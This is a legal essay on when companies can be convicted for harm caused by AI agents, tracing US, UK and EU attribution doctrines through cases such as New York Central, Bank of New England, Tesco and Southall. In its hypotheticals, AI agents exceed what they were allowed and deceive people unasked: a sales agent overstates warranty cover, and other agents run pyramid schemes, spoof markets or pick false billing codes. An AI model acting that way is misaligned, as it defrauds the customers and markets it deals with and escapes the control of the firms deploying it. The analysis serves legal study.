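# Corporate criminal liability for harm caused by AI agents: United States, United Kingdom and European Union

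## What it takes to convict a company, and where AI agents fit

Corporate criminal liability allows a state to prosecute and punish a company itself, separately from the people who own, run or work for it. A company is a legal person, so it can hold property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. In the United States and the United Kingdom, courts can also convict it of a crime. Practice varies across the European Union, and Germany, for example, reserves criminal guilt for human beings. Convictions are routine in some fields. *Corporate Criminal Liability*, a 2022 options paper from the Law Commission, the public body that reviews the law of England and Wales, reports more than 5,000 convictions of companies and other organisations in the year to September 2020, many of them for breaches of environmental or trading rules. American federal courts sentenced 110 organisations in fiscal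 year 2025, most often for environmental crimes and fraud, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations*.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as sending messages or running commands, with little or no human approval of each step. Some companies build agents (developers), some use them (deployers), and some do both. Agents have already caused harm that nobody ordered, and in 2026 some broke into the computer systems of outside organisations. An agent is not a legal person, so only a human being or a company can be prosecuted for the harm. Nearly all the rules for convicting a company start from something that human beings did, knew or neglected.

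### The act and the state of mind

A crime ordinarily has two parts. The conduct element (*actus reus*) is the act that the offence forbids. The fault element (*mens rea*, or guilty mind) is the state of mind the defendant must have had when committing that act. According to *Mens Rea* (Foster, 2021), a survey for the research service of the US Congress, scholars date the maxim behind this pairing to about a thousand years ago.

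The leading opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Borden v. United States* (2021) lists four states of mind, from most to least blameworthy: purpose (which English lawyers usually call intention), knowledge, recklessness and negligence. The standard definitions come from the *Model Penal Code*, a model statute produced in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a body of legal scholars and practitioners. Many US states have copied it in whole or part.

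A dealer who sells a used car with a false mileage on the dial acts purposely if deceiving the buyer is the dealer's "conscious object", and knowingly if the dealer is aware that the figure is false. Being aware of a high probability that it is false also counts as knowledge, unless the dealer actually believes it is true. A reckless dealer consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the figure is false, for example after noticing pedals far too worn for the 20,000 miles shown. A negligent dealer should have noticed the pedals but did not. Under the Code, both recklessness and negligence require a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved, so the ordinary carelessness that is enough for a civil claim is not enough for a crime.

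Strict-liability offences rank below negligence and require only the forbidden act, regardless of the defendant's state of mind. When Congress leaves the mental element out of a statute, American courts normally presume that it wanted one, except for "public welfare" offences, which exist mainly to protect the public rather than to punish wrongdoers. Federal crimes of negligence are also rare, though Foster gives the example of certain discharges of pollutants. Fraud and computer intrusion, the crimes that come up most readily with AI agents, require mental states near the top of the scale.

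AI agents also complicate the conduct element. The *Model Penal Code* defines an act as a bodily movement, and it punishes a failure to act only where the offence expressly covers omissions or the law imposes a duty to act. A message that an agent sends to a customer is not anyone's bodily movement. The Law Commission's discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025) had to assume, in a worked example, that the company "made" the statements its AI system sent out.

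### Whose act, and whose mind

A company has no body or mind, so the law needs rules, called rules of attribution, for deciding whose acts and thoughts count as the company's. Lord Hoffmann gave the classic account in *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v The Securities Commission Co*, a 1995 Privy Council case from New Zealand. He said that there is no "company as such", only the applicable rules, and that saying a company cannot do something means that no one's act would count as the company doing it. Whether a company knew a fact therefore depends on whose knowledge the rules treat as the company's.

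Strict-liability offences are the easy case, because the prosecution does not have to prove a state of mind, and English courts often hold a company liable for what its employees and agents did. Offences that require fault are harder, and legislators and judges have dealt with them in three broad ways.

The oldest way to convict a company is to identify one human being who committed the crime and treat that crime as the company's. The rules differ on whose crimes count. Under the US federal rule of respondeat superior, any employee's crime counts if it fell within the scope of the job and was at least partly meant to benefit the company. The English identification doctrine covers only people who are the company's "directing mind and will", in practice mostly directors, but newer UK legislation also covers senior managers.

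A different approach, which American lawyers call collective knowledge, applies when no single employee knew enough to be guilty but several each knew a part. The court combines what they knew and treats the total as the company's knowledge.

The remaining family of rules bases liability on the company's own fault in how it ran its business, supervised its people and responded to risk. Australian federal law, for example, lets a court attribute intention to a company whose culture or procedures encouraged or permitted the offence. The UK's failure-to-prevent offences and the EU's lack-of-supervision liability also belong to this family. For crimes of negligence, the Law Commission concluded that courts should be able to convict a company that was collectively negligent even if no individual was, perhaps because nobody had been given the job of dealing with the danger. Most rules in this family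 apply only if a human has committed a crime, and when an AI agent causes the harm, there may be no such crime.

### An agent as a tool, and an agent that acts unasked

When a person deliberately uses an agent to commit a crime, the agent is a tool, and existing law can deal with the case. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a 2026 guide for practising lawyers, takes the view that using AI leaves this person's legal position essentially unchanged. An early example is the flash crash of 2010. Navinder Sarao, trading from the UK, ran an algorithm that helped cause US stock markets to fall by about a trillion dollars within 20 minutes, and investigators followed the algorithm's digital trail back to him.

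Using an unwitting person to carry out a crime does not protect the criminal either. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) recalls the old English case of Saunders, who gave his wife a poisoned apple, which she innocently passed to their child. The court convicted Saunders, not his wife, of the child's murder. Krook similarly reasons that when an AI agent hires people online for small errands that add up to a crime, those who know nothing of the plan are innocent, and responsibility passes to whoever started it.

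But there may be nobody guilty at the top of the chain. In Krook's example, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and the agent, unasked, sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people to run it. Neither the user nor the developer intended a crime. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) calls such cases "Hard AI Crimes", in which a machine does what would be a crime if a person did it and no identifiable person is criminally to blame. Abbott and Sarch expected most AI crimes to be easier, since the conduct can usually be reduced to what some culpable person did. That is not possible when thousands of people contributed to a system and nobody can practicably sort out who did what, or when several lapses, each too small to deserve punishment, combine into a large harm.

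*'Hard AI Crime'* (Nerantzi and Sartor, 2024) sets a stricter test. The agent must choose its own actions in pursuit of the goal it was given, without human involvement. Its builders and users must not have intended the crime or been reasonably able to foresee it. Where an offence requires an ulterior aim, the agent must have acted for that aim. The paper's example is a self-learning trading agent with the goal of maximising profit, which discovers that spoofing (placing orders it will cancel, to move the price) is more profitable than honest trading.

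A liability gap exists when a harm would be a crime if a person had caused it, but no court can convict any person or company for it. The Law Commission, which also uses the term for civil liability, gives the example of a company that lets an AI system handle all its messages to investors. The system learns that false statements about the company's products win more agreements, and no employee reads the messages before they go out. Section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012 makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly make a false statement in order to induce someone to enter an investment agreement. Knowledge is difficult to prove because nobody at the company had seen a false statement. To prove recklessness, the prosecutor must show that the company was aware of the risk of false statements and unreasonably took it. The company may reply that the risk looked remote given how it had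 developed and deployed the system. If that argument succeeds, nobody has committed an offence, even though investors were misled into agreements.

The size of the gap depends mainly on recklessness. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal article on tracing blame through AI systems, makes the broad claim that the machine's own decisions separate people so far from the harm that they lack the required state of mind. That seems right for intention, and for knowledge of a particular message or command. It is less convincing for less demanding mental states such as recklessness, which depend on what people knew about the agent before it acted.

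Just Security illustrates this with the California case of Marjorie Knoller, who kept two large, aggressive dogs, ignored repeated warnings and about 30 incidents, and went on walking them unmuzzled through her apartment building until they killed a neighbour. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder, although she had not wanted the death. The state's supreme court reviewed the case in 2007 and held that the charge required awareness of endangering life. A developer who ignored specific and repeated warnings about a model might be in a similar position. Vaguer knowledge will probably not be enough. An Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over a fatal fuel-tank fire in its Pinto car, although prosecutors argued that its executives knew of the design flaw.

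Some scholars would close more of the gap by locating the fault in the decision to deploy an unpredictable agent. Nerantzi and Sartor call this the "foreseeable unforeseeability" approach and note the objection that society may accept the risk for the sake of the benefits. Applied without limits, the approach would make almost every deployer reckless, which is hard to reconcile with a definition of recklessness that requires a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

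### What a conviction adds

A liability gap is not necessarily a defect, since people cause plenty of harm without committing crimes. The Law Commission says the question is whether a given gap defeats the purposes for which the law imposes liability. Civil law may also already cover the loss. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation after its website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

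Damages do not always deter, though. A firm that wrongly takes £1 million and has an even chance of paying it back gains £500,000 on average. A regulator with the power to impose large enough fines could remove that expected gain without a criminal court.

A regulator cannot condemn a company as a criminal court can. According to Abbott and Sarch, a conviction marks the conduct as culpable and the defendant as an offender, and a civil penalty does neither. They doubt that this condemnation is worth much in most AI cases, and they generally prefer wider civil liability. A conviction may also bar a company from tendering for public contracts.

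American judges can put a company on probation, during which it must meet conditions set by the court. They did so with 84 of the 110 organisations they sentenced in fiscal 2025, and ordered 18 of the 110 to develop a compliance and ethics programme, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Chapter Eight Sentencing Components*. The median fine was $500,000 and the average about $38 million, so a few very large cases account for most of the money. British courts can generally only fine a company, although particular statutes let them order it to publicise its conviction or put right what went wrong. The Law Commission wanted publicity orders to be available for every offence but saw little benefit in a general power to order reforms, because a regulator would have to check that the company had complied, and that regulator would probably have powers of its own. Court-ordered reform of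 a company's AI systems is therefore realistic mainly in the United States, and even there most sentences don't include an order to develop a compliance programme.

### The warranty example

An invented case can be used to test every doctrine on the same facts. A firm with 900 staff and a turnover of £200 million sells warranties and deploys an AI sales agent to chat with customers. In about 133,000 chats, the agent tells 4,000 customers that the warranty covers faults that its terms exclude. Each of them pays £300, which brings the firm £1.2 million. Nobody told the agent to make these statements. A human salesperson who knew they were false and made them to get the sale would be committing fraud.

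Three employees each knew a relevant fact, but no director knew any of this. Tester A saw false statements in 3% of test chats, the same rate later found in chats with real customers. Operations manager B knew that human review of the chats was switched off. C, the head of sales, read that the agent "may overstate cover" and launched it.

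## United States, 1909 to 2016: the employee's crime and collected knowledge

If the warranty firm had sold its policies to Americans, a federal prosecutor would start by looking for an employee who had committed fraud. The federal rule that makes a company guilty of an employee's crime goes back to a 1909 case about the price of shipping sugar.

### The railroad's rebates

In the spring of 1904 the New York Central railroad's published rate for carrying sugar from New York to Detroit was 23 cents per 100 pounds. To keep a Detroit dealer, W. H. Edgar & Son, from sending its sugar by water, the railroad's traffic managers agreed by private letter that Edgar would in effect pay 18 cents. The railroad collected the full rate and later refunded five cents through the sugar refiners' agent. The Elkins Act of 1903 made such rebates a crime. A jury convicted the assistant traffic manager and the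 railroad, and the court fined him $6,000 and the railroad $108,000.

In *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the railroad's arguments that a fine punished innocent shareholders, and that no crime could be the company's own because neither the board nor the shareholders could lawfully authorise one. In civil cases, judges already made employers pay for wrongs that employees committed in the course of their work, even against orders. The justices said they were going "only a step farther" by applying the same principle to a crime. They also noted that illegal rebates enriched the railroads, and that prosecuting individuals alone had not stopped the practice.

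The Elkins Act provided that an employee's act counted as the railroad's, so the ruling could have been limited to that statute. Lower courts instead developed it into the general rule for federal crimes, respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer"). Under this rule, a company is criminally liable when an employee or agent commits a crime within the scope of the work and means at least in part to benefit the company.

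The railroad's managers met all three, since setting rates was their job and the rebates kept a customer. In this branch of the law, an "agent" is someone who acts on another's behalf and under the other's control, such as a broker, not a piece of software.

For serious offences, many states use a narrower rule from the *Model Penal Code*, which requires that the board or a "high managerial agent" authorised, committed or recklessly tolerated the crime. Under the federal rule, a crime by even the most junior employee can make the company liable.

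### Orders to the contrary

In *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corporation*, Browning (1972) ruled that a company cannot defend itself against an antitrust charge by showing that it had forbidden the crime. Federal courts have since applied the same rule to other crimes.

Hotels, restaurants and their suppliers in Portland, Oregon, had formed an association to attract conventions. It asked suppliers to give it 1% of their sales to member hotels, and the hotels agreed to buy less from any supplier that did not pay. Western International Hotels, a member, brought the appeal. Its president testified that pressing suppliers in this way was against company policy. The manager of its Portland hotel and his assistant had twice told the hotel's purchasing agent to stay out of the boycott. The purchasing agent threatened a supplier anyway and testified that he did so because he was angry with the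 supplier's representative.

The appeal court upheld the company's conviction. Browning reasoned that owners press their staff for profits, so staff are unlikely to take a general direction to obey the law very seriously when obeying it costs money. The company also keeps the gains from the crime. The threat of conviction therefore gives owners a reason to make sure employees comply. The jury had acquitted the company's hotel manager, but what he did and said at work still counted against the company.

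In a milder remark in the opinion, Browning wrote that the company could not clear itself with general instructions unless it also enforced them by means "commensurate with the obvious risks". Federal courts have not turned this remark into a compliance defence, although it might suggest that a company with strong enforcement should be acquitted. Good precautions may still persuade a prosecutor not to bring charges, or lead to a lower fine.

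### Adding up what employees knew

Respondeat superior requires one guilty person, but in a large organisation the knowledge that would make someone guilty may be spread among several people. The leading case on this problem concerned cash withdrawals at a branch of the Bank of New England. Treasury rules required banks to report every cash transaction of more than $10,000 within 15 days, and a wilful failure to report was a felony if it was part of a large enough pattern. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, a regular customer, James McDonough, handed a teller two to four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and received a single bundle of cash worth more than $10,000. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

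Prosecutors charged the bank, McDonough and two former head tellers. The tellers and McDonough won acquittals, and the jury convicted the bank on 31 counts.

To prove wilfulness, the government had to show that the bank knew of the duty to report and intended to disobey it. The trial judge told the jurors that they could find knowledge if one employee knew that such withdrawals were reportable. They could also combine what different employees knew, so that if A knew one facet of the requirement, B another and C a third, the bank knew them all. They could find intent if one employee had wilfully failed to file a report, or if the failure came from "flagrant organizational indifference". In judging indifference, they were to consider what the bank had done to teach its staff the law, how it checked that they complied, and how it responded to warnings.

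The bank complained that these instructions let a jury convict it for poor internal communication, which is negligence at most. In *United States v. Bank of New England*, Bownes (1987) answered for the appeal court that large corporations divide up knowledge as they divide up work, and that the corporation's knowledge is the sum of those parts. A company therefore cannot claim innocence on the ground that no single person knew all the parts. On intent, the Supreme Court had already accepted that disregard of a regulatory statute and indifference to its requirements could amount to wilfulness.

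A former teller testified that a head teller knew McDonough's withdrawals were reportable, and once deliberately filed no report because he was "a good customer". Staff had speculated that he was a bookmaker. A memo, the branch manual and an auditor had all told staff to add up a customer's same-day transactions. A jury that believed the former teller could have convicted the bank on one employee's wilful act alone, so it is hard to know how much the verdict depended on pooled knowledge.

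### Why intent is harder to pool

Later courts have mostly accepted that a company's knowledge can combine what several people knew, but have resisted combining several people's states of mind to find an intent to deceive. In *Southland v. INSpire*, a 2004 securities-fraud appeal, Judge Garwood looked to the state of mind of the officials who made or approved a company's statement, not to everything its employees collectively knew.

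The D.C. Circuit (2009), the federal appeals court in Washington, reasoned similarly in the government's civil racketeering case against the tobacco companies. It was "dubious" of collective intent but did not need to decide the point, because it could infer the intent of particular executives. Company scientists had found that smoking was addictive, internal memos accepted the finding, and a chief executive then publicly denied it. The court held that a judge may infer from such a sequence that the speaker meant to deceive, even without proof that the memos had reached the speaker. The same inference could be drawn against an AI developer whose executives publicly deny a danger that its own researchers have documented. The crime would then be the executives' false statement, not anything the AI agent did.

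The fullest discussion of collected knowledge came in a case against Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC). SAIC advised the US nuclear regulator on recycling radioactive material and had promised to disclose conflicts of interest, but it also worked for other companies involved in such recycling. The government sued under the False Claims Act, a civil statute against knowingly false claims for public money. The trial judge told the jury to treat everything that SAIC's employees knew as "one collective pool of information", and the judgment against the company was about $6.5 million.

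Tatel (2010), in *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation*, set aside the fraud part of that judgment and ordered a new trial. The instruction allowed SAIC to be held liable even if no employee knew of both the contract and the conflicting work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to find conflicts. That would turn a communication failure into fraud. But the statute also covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. Tatel wrote that if a company's structure prevented it from learning that its claims were false, that may itself be proof of recklessness.

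These three were civil cases, so they do not overrule Bank of New England. Tatel distinguished that case instead of rejecting it, partly because the intent there had depended on specific employees. This is a narrow reading, since the jury could also have convicted on organisational indifference alone.

The indifference theory came up again in the prosecution of the Californian utility PG&E, after one of its gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno in September 2010 and killed eight people. Prosecutors charged the company, but no employee, with knowingly and wilfully breaking pipeline-safety rules, including duties to gather data on old pipes and assess the threats to them. Before the trial, Judge Thelton Henderson accepted that a company can wilfully disregard a legal duty to prevent violations if its employees' combined knowledge shows that it failed to carry out that duty. In August 2016 the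 jury convicted PG&E on five safety counts and one of obstructing the accident investigation, and acquitted it on six other counts. The court fined the company $3 million.

In both prosecutions a statute required the company itself to file a report or assess a pipe, so its failure to act was the conduct element and only its state of mind remained in dispute. If a bank handed its cash reports to an AI agent and the agent stopped filing them, the bank would still have failed to report, and jurors could ask what its staff collectively knew and how indifferent the bank was. Pooling employees' knowledge helps prosecutors much less where the crime is something the agent did and no statute required the company to prevent it.

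### The officer in charge

For a few offences, prosecutors can convict a senior person who neither took part in the violation nor knew of it. The Supreme Court developed this responsible-officer doctrine in two cases under the federal food and drug laws.

Joseph Dotterweich ran a company in Buffalo that bought drugs from manufacturers and repacked them under its own label. Some of its shipments were adulterated or misbranded. The jury convicted Dotterweich but not the company. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four, holding that the offence covered everyone with a "responsible share" in the forbidden transaction, whether or not they knew of any wrongdoing. The majority thought Congress had chosen to put the risk on people who could at least find out about the danger, rather than on consumers, who could not.

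*United States v. Park* (1975) applied the rule to a much larger business. John Park was chief executive of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in its Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and in its Baltimore warehouse in 1971, and wrote to Park about Baltimore. When they returned to Baltimore in 1972, they still found signs of rodents. Park said he had delegated the matter to people he trusted. The Court upheld his conviction because his position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the violation and he had not done so. An officer has a defence if he or she was "powerless" to prevent the violation. Park was fined only $250, but in 2016 an appeal court upheld three-month jail terms for two egg-company executives after a salmonella outbreak.

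The doctrine applies easily to AI agents within its narrow field. Suppose a drug wholesaler lets an agent choose what to ship, and the agent sends out mislabelled medicine. The basic offence requires no state of mind and covers anyone who causes such a shipment, so the wholesaler is guilty. So is an executive who had the authority to prevent the error and failed to use it. The executive could hardly claim to have been powerless because the agent's reasoning was opaque, since the executive could have kept a person checking the orders. Executives therefore have a strong reason to monitor agents, because *Park* makes them responsible for finding and correcting violations.

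Fraud and computer intrusion are not offences of this kind. A 2025 article on Mondaq, which publishes lawyers' commentary, suggests that legislatures might extend the doctrine to the use of AI agents. It also cites an appeal court's view that a mere "responsible relation" to a wrong is generally not enough to justify imprisonment.

### The AI agent is not an employee

Respondeat superior would be a severe rule for companies if AI agents counted as their employees or legal agents, because neither a company's instructions nor its good safeguards would be a defense. Some scholars have proposed treating AI this way, but existing law does not. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the standard summary of agency law, defines agency as a relationship between persons. Section 1.04(5) defines a person as a human being or an entity with the legal capacity to hold rights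 and owe obligations. Comment e to that section states that a computer program cannot be an agent. Programs are "instrumentalities" of the people who use them, even when they malfunction in ways that nobody anticipated.

A restatement does not bind courts, and this one predates modern AI. Under it, an AI agent has no act or intent that the law can attribute to the company, so a prosecutor must find a human employee who used the agent criminally. The same is true when an agent breaks into someone else's computer, because the federal hacking statute mostly requires intentional or knowing conduct.

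Under the rule applied to the Portland hotels, a company is guilty if a human salesperson lies to customers against express orders, but if an AI agent does the same, the company is guilty only if a member of staff is. A firm that replaces its sales team with software may therefore reduce its criminal exposure without misleading fewer people.

The Mondaq article gives two examples. A struggling hospital tells an AI agent to maximise receipts without breaking the law, and after some months the agent starts choosing false billing codes that increase government payments. A trading firm's agent, whose training material includes an outdated legal code, concludes that spoofing is legal and spoofs extensively. According to the article, nobody in either organisation acted "knowingly" or "willfully", and people were negligent at worst. That is probably right on the facts as stated, but it would be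 less clear if a hospital finance manager saw the receipts jump and deliberately avoided asking why, because federal courts generally let juries infer knowledge from such conduct. The hospital could also face a civil suit under the False Claims Act, where reckless disregard is enough.

### The warranty firm in an American court

The most likely charge against the warranty firm is wire fraud, the use of electronic communications to carry out a scheme to get money by deception. C, the head of sales, is the obvious person to investigate. Launching a sales tool was part of C's job and meant to bring in sales, so the prosecutor would have little trouble proving scope or benefit. C made no statement to any customer, but federal law treats a person who wilfully causes a criminal act as having committed it.

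That leaves C's state of mind. C had read that the agent "may overstate cover" but did not know how often it would, which falls well short of a plan to deceive. But some courts accept reckless indifference to the truth as proof of intent to defraud, as the D.C. Circuit did for the tobacco executives. Much would then depend on how C responded to the warning. If C asked how serious the problem was and received a reassuring answer, C was careless at worst. If C replied that overstating cover was good for business, both C and the firm committed fraud, whatever the firm's code of conduct said. The firm could still be convicted if C were acquitted, but only on evidence that C or another employee had the necessary intent.

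On the facts given, C alone is probably not enough. Adding what A and B knew makes the firm's knowledge look much worse. A knew that 3% of test chats contained false statements, and B knew that no human was reviewing the real ones. At a 3% rate, the chance that even 200 chats would contain no false statement is about one in 440. Taken together, the three employees' knowledge shows that the firm launched an agent that was practically certain to mislead thousands of people, with nobody checking it, though no single employee knew this.

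A court that followed Bownes could let the jury combine these facts. But they prove knowledge, and fraud requires an intent to deceive, which none of the three had. The prosecutor could argue that organisational indifference supplies the missing intent. That argument worked against the bank because the law required it to file reports and it did not care enough to comply. The fraud statute imposes no comparable duty to supervise a sales agent, so a judge would have to extend the theory well beyond the bank and pipeline cases. The firm would most likely avoid conviction.

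Pooling could also discourage testing. A's results are the most damaging item in the pool, and without them the firm's collected knowledge would amount to a vague warning and a disabled review. But the indifference theory gives firms a reason to test, since the jurors in the bank case were to consider what the bank had done to check compliance. A firm that fixes the problems its tests find has little to fear from either theory, but one that ignores them is in the worst position, which is roughly what happened here.

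### Too broad and too narrow

Critics have complained about respondeat superior for more than a century, usually because it lets courts convict too many companies. Thomas agrees in a 2021 law review article, *Corporate Criminal Law Is Too Broad—Worse, It's Too Narrow*. A company can be guilty because of one rogue employee whom its managers tried hard to stop. It can even be guilty of a fraud in which it was the victim.

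But the rule also misses wrongs whose elements are spread among several employees, and wrongs in which nobody can separate one person's contribution from another's. Thomas thinks this is now the more serious fault. People most readily blame the organisation itself for these wrongs, because organisations exist to divide up work and combine the results. So the rule is least able to reach a company when the moral case against it is strongest. Thomas expects decisions by algorithm to make this worse, because they make it even harder to trace a wrong to one offender. The warranty firm fits this description closely.

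Prosecutors can mitigate only one of the two faults. They can decline to charge a company that the rule covers unfairly, and Thomas believes that such restraint has contained much of the excess, but they cannot charge a company that the rule leaves out. Thomas also suspects that the need for one guilty individual helps to explain why the few corporate prosecutions are mostly of very small firms, where it is easier to see who did what.

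Silver (2023), in *When Should the Master Answer?*, objects to the rule on a different ground. Silver argues that being criminally responsible for an act means being answerable for it, or being the one who can properly be asked for the reasons behind it. If an employee blackmails an official to win a contract, only the employee can give those reasons. The firm may guess them correctly, but it has no authority to settle them, so it does not deserve to be punished for the employee's crime. Silver sets aside the argument that the rule deters, which Browning relied on.

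The objection looks weaker when an AI agent takes the employee's place. The agent has no private life or grudges that could explain its conduct, and the company chose its goal, its instructions and the checks on its work. The company is therefore the natural one to ask why the warranty agent was talking to customers unsupervised. Under American federal law, however, courts still examine the company's employees one at a time.

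## United Kingdom, 1915 to 2018: the directing mind

Under the identification doctrine, an English prosecutor who charged a company with fraud or manslaughter had to show that someone at or near the top was guilty, whereas an American prosecutor could convict a company through its most junior employee. The doctrine began in a civil case about a ship that ran aground.

### The brain and the hands

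A ship belonging to Lennard's Carrying Company ran aground and lost its cargo after poor maintenance caused its engines to fail, according to a lecture published by Lincoln's Inn (2018). By statute, a shipowner did not have to pay if the loss happened without the owner's "actual fault or privity", meaning without personal blame or knowledge. Because the owner was a company, the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, had to decide whose blame was the company's own. In 1915 Viscount Haldane held that it was Mr Lennard's, because he managed the ship for the company. If Lennard was the company's "directing mind", his action was "the very action of the company itself", not that of a servant for whom an employer has to pay.

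Criminal courts took up the idea in 1944, when they held that a company could be guilty of conspiracy through its managing director. In the 1950s Lord Denning compared a company to a human body, with directors and managers as its brain and other staff as "nothing more than hands to do the work". He left it unclear whether the brain included, for example, a shop manager who regularly made decisions.

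### The shop manager in Northwich

The House of Lords answered this question in *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971). In September 1969 a pensioner, Thomas Coane, went to buy washing powder at a Tesco store in Northwich, Cheshire, where a poster in the window offered it at 2s 11d. He found only full-price packets, and the cashier charged him 3s 11d. An assistant had refilled the shelf the evening before without telling the manager, John Clement, that the cheap packets had run out. The next morning Clement wrote "All special offers O.K." in the store's record book without checking the shelf.

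The Trade Descriptions Act 1968 made it an offence to advertise a price lower than the real one, whatever the trader's state of mind. But traders had a defence if they had taken all reasonable precautions and the offence was due to "another person". Tesco blamed Clement, who worked under a branch inspector who visited every week, an area controller, a regional director and the board. The magistrates accepted that this was a good system of supervision but convicted Tesco anyway, because they thought a company's own manager could not be "another person". An appeal court upheld the conviction for a different reason, that Clement's failure to supervise his staff was Tesco's failure.

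The Lords quashed Tesco's conviction. Lord Reid wrote that the board, the managing director and perhaps other superior officers "speak and act as the company", while their subordinates carry out orders, even if they have some discretion. If the board delegates part of its functions with full discretion to act independently of its instructions, the delegate acts as the company within that part. Tesco's board had not done this, since Clement, the store manager, took orders from three layers of supervisors. Lord Diplock took a more formal approach and identified the company with the people entrusted with its powers by its constitution, or by the directors acting under it.

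To be acquitted, Tesco had to prove that it had a proper system, and Reid warned that a "paper scheme" with perfunctory enforcement would not be enough. In later cases courts used the same definition of who counts as the company for crimes such as fraud, which have no defence of this kind because the prosecution must prove a guilty mind. A company charged with fraud is therefore acquitted if its directing mind is innocent, even if it took no precautions.

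Within six weeks of the ruling, an MP complained in the House of Commons that nobody had expected a large firm to be able to escape liability by blaming one of its managers (Hansard, 1971). The minister replied that the Act still protected shoppers and declined to change it.

### Whose knowledge the statute counts

The Privy Council offered an alternative to the directing mind test in *Meridian*, the 1995 case in which Lord Hoffmann set out his account of attribution. The chief investment officer and a senior portfolio manager of Meridian, a Hong Kong investment company, secretly used money it managed to help buy 49% of a cash-rich New Zealand company, planning to repay Meridian out of that company's funds. New Zealand law required anyone who knew that they had acquired a large shareholding to disclose it at once. Meridian did not disclose the purchase, and its board and managing director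 did not know about it.

The New Zealand appeal court had found against Meridian by treating the chief investment officer as its directing mind. Lord Hoffmann thought this unnecessary. He said that when the usual rules would defeat the purpose of a statute meant to apply to companies, the court should work out whose act or knowledge the statute was meant to count. This statute was meant to reveal quickly who was buying, so the court should count the knowledge of the person who made the purchase with the company's authority, however far below the board that person ranked.

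Judges had already read some other statutes this way. In 1995 the House of Lords held concrete suppliers liable for price-fixing by local managers who had defied their boards' clear orders, much as an American court would have. The same year, the Court of Appeal upheld British Steel's conviction for a workplace-safety offence, rejecting its argument that its directing mind had taken reasonable care.

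*Meridian* may be the most promising of the older English authorities for dealing with AI agents, because a judge who follows it starts from the purpose of the statute. If a fund's trading agent built up a large shareholding and no employee noticed, the fund would disclose nothing, and the purpose of the disclosure law would be defeated just as it was in 1990. But Hoffmann's rules attribute the knowledge of humans to companies, and here no human would know. A court would have to go further and treat what the fund's own systems recorded as the fund's knowledge.

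The criminal courts have applied *Meridian* cautiously. In a 2011 case, the judges refused to attribute to the paper company St Regis the state of mind of the manager responsible for its environmental duties. They held that *Tesco* remained the ordinary rule for crimes requiring a guilty mind, unless the statute indicated a broader one.

### Zeebrugge and Southall

The rule's weakness with large companies became obvious after the Herald of Free Enterprise disaster. In March 1987 the ferry left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. A public inquiry found fault at every level of the operating company's management. Prosecutors charged the company, P&O European Ferries, with manslaughter. The trial judge accepted in principle that a company could commit that crime, but in 1990 he directed the jury to acquit, because the evidence did not show that any one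 person senior enough to be treated in law as the company was guilty.

Ten years after the Herald sank, a high-speed train from Swansea to London hit a freight train at Southall, killing seven people and injuring 151. The train had two safety systems meant to stop it passing a red signal. One, in common use since the 1950s, had been deliberately switched off. The other, a system that the operator, Great Western, was piloting, was also off. The driver, alone in the cab, missed two warning signals and braked too late when he saw the red one.

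The prosecution argued that Great Western itself owed its passengers a safe system of operating trains and had grossly failed to provide one, so there was no need to find a guilty manager. The trial judge disagreed. Lashmar and Finn (1999) reported in *Charges are dropped over train deaths* that the manslaughter charges against both the company and the driver were then dropped. Great Western instead pleaded guilty to a health and safety offence and paid a £1.5 million fine for what the judge called "a serious fault of senior management", but no senior manager was charged.

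The Attorney General asked the Court of Appeal to review the point. The Independent reported that the government hoped for a ruling that would make convictions easier, since another crash, at Paddington, had by then killed 31 people. In *Attorney General's Reference No 2 of 1999* (2000), the court agreed that gross negligence manslaughter does not require proof of anyone's state of mind. But it held that a company could be guilty only if an identified individual was grossly negligent and that person's conduct counted as the company's. The judges said the identification principle was "just as relevant to the actus reus as to mens rea", meaning that it applies to the criminal act as well as the state of mind.

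The prosecution argued as a fallback that a series of small management failures could add up to one gross failure by the company. The court rejected this too, finding no judicial support for it. It relied on an earlier ruling, arising from the Zeebrugge inquest, that evidence against one defendant cannot strengthen the case against another. English law therefore has no equivalent of the American doctrine of collective knowledge. The judges thought any change was for Parliament, and a draft bill from the Law Commission had been available for almost four years. Parliament created a separate offence of corporate manslaughter in 2007.

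For AI agents, the Southall ruling is a bigger obstacle to prosecutors than *Tesco*. Gross negligence does not require anyone to have intended or known anything, so it might otherwise have closed much of the liability gap. If an agent running a signalling system caused a crash, and the blame was spread among the engineers who tested it, the managers who approved it and the staff who stopped checking it, the company would have had the same answer as Great Western.

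### The chief executive of Barclays

The Barclays case concerned a chief executive, whereas the person at fault in *Tesco* ran one shop. Barclays avoided a government bailout during the 2008 banking crisis by raising £4.4 billion in June and £6.8 billion in November, partly from investors in Qatar. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes complex fraud, alleged that the Qatari investors had insisted on more commission than the bank was publicly offering, and that senior executives hid the extra in two sham agreements for "advisory services", worth £42 million and £280 million. It charged the bank and several executives with conspiracy to commit fraud. It also accused the bank of unlawfully lending Qatar $3 billion to buy the bank's own shares. The executives denied any dishonesty.

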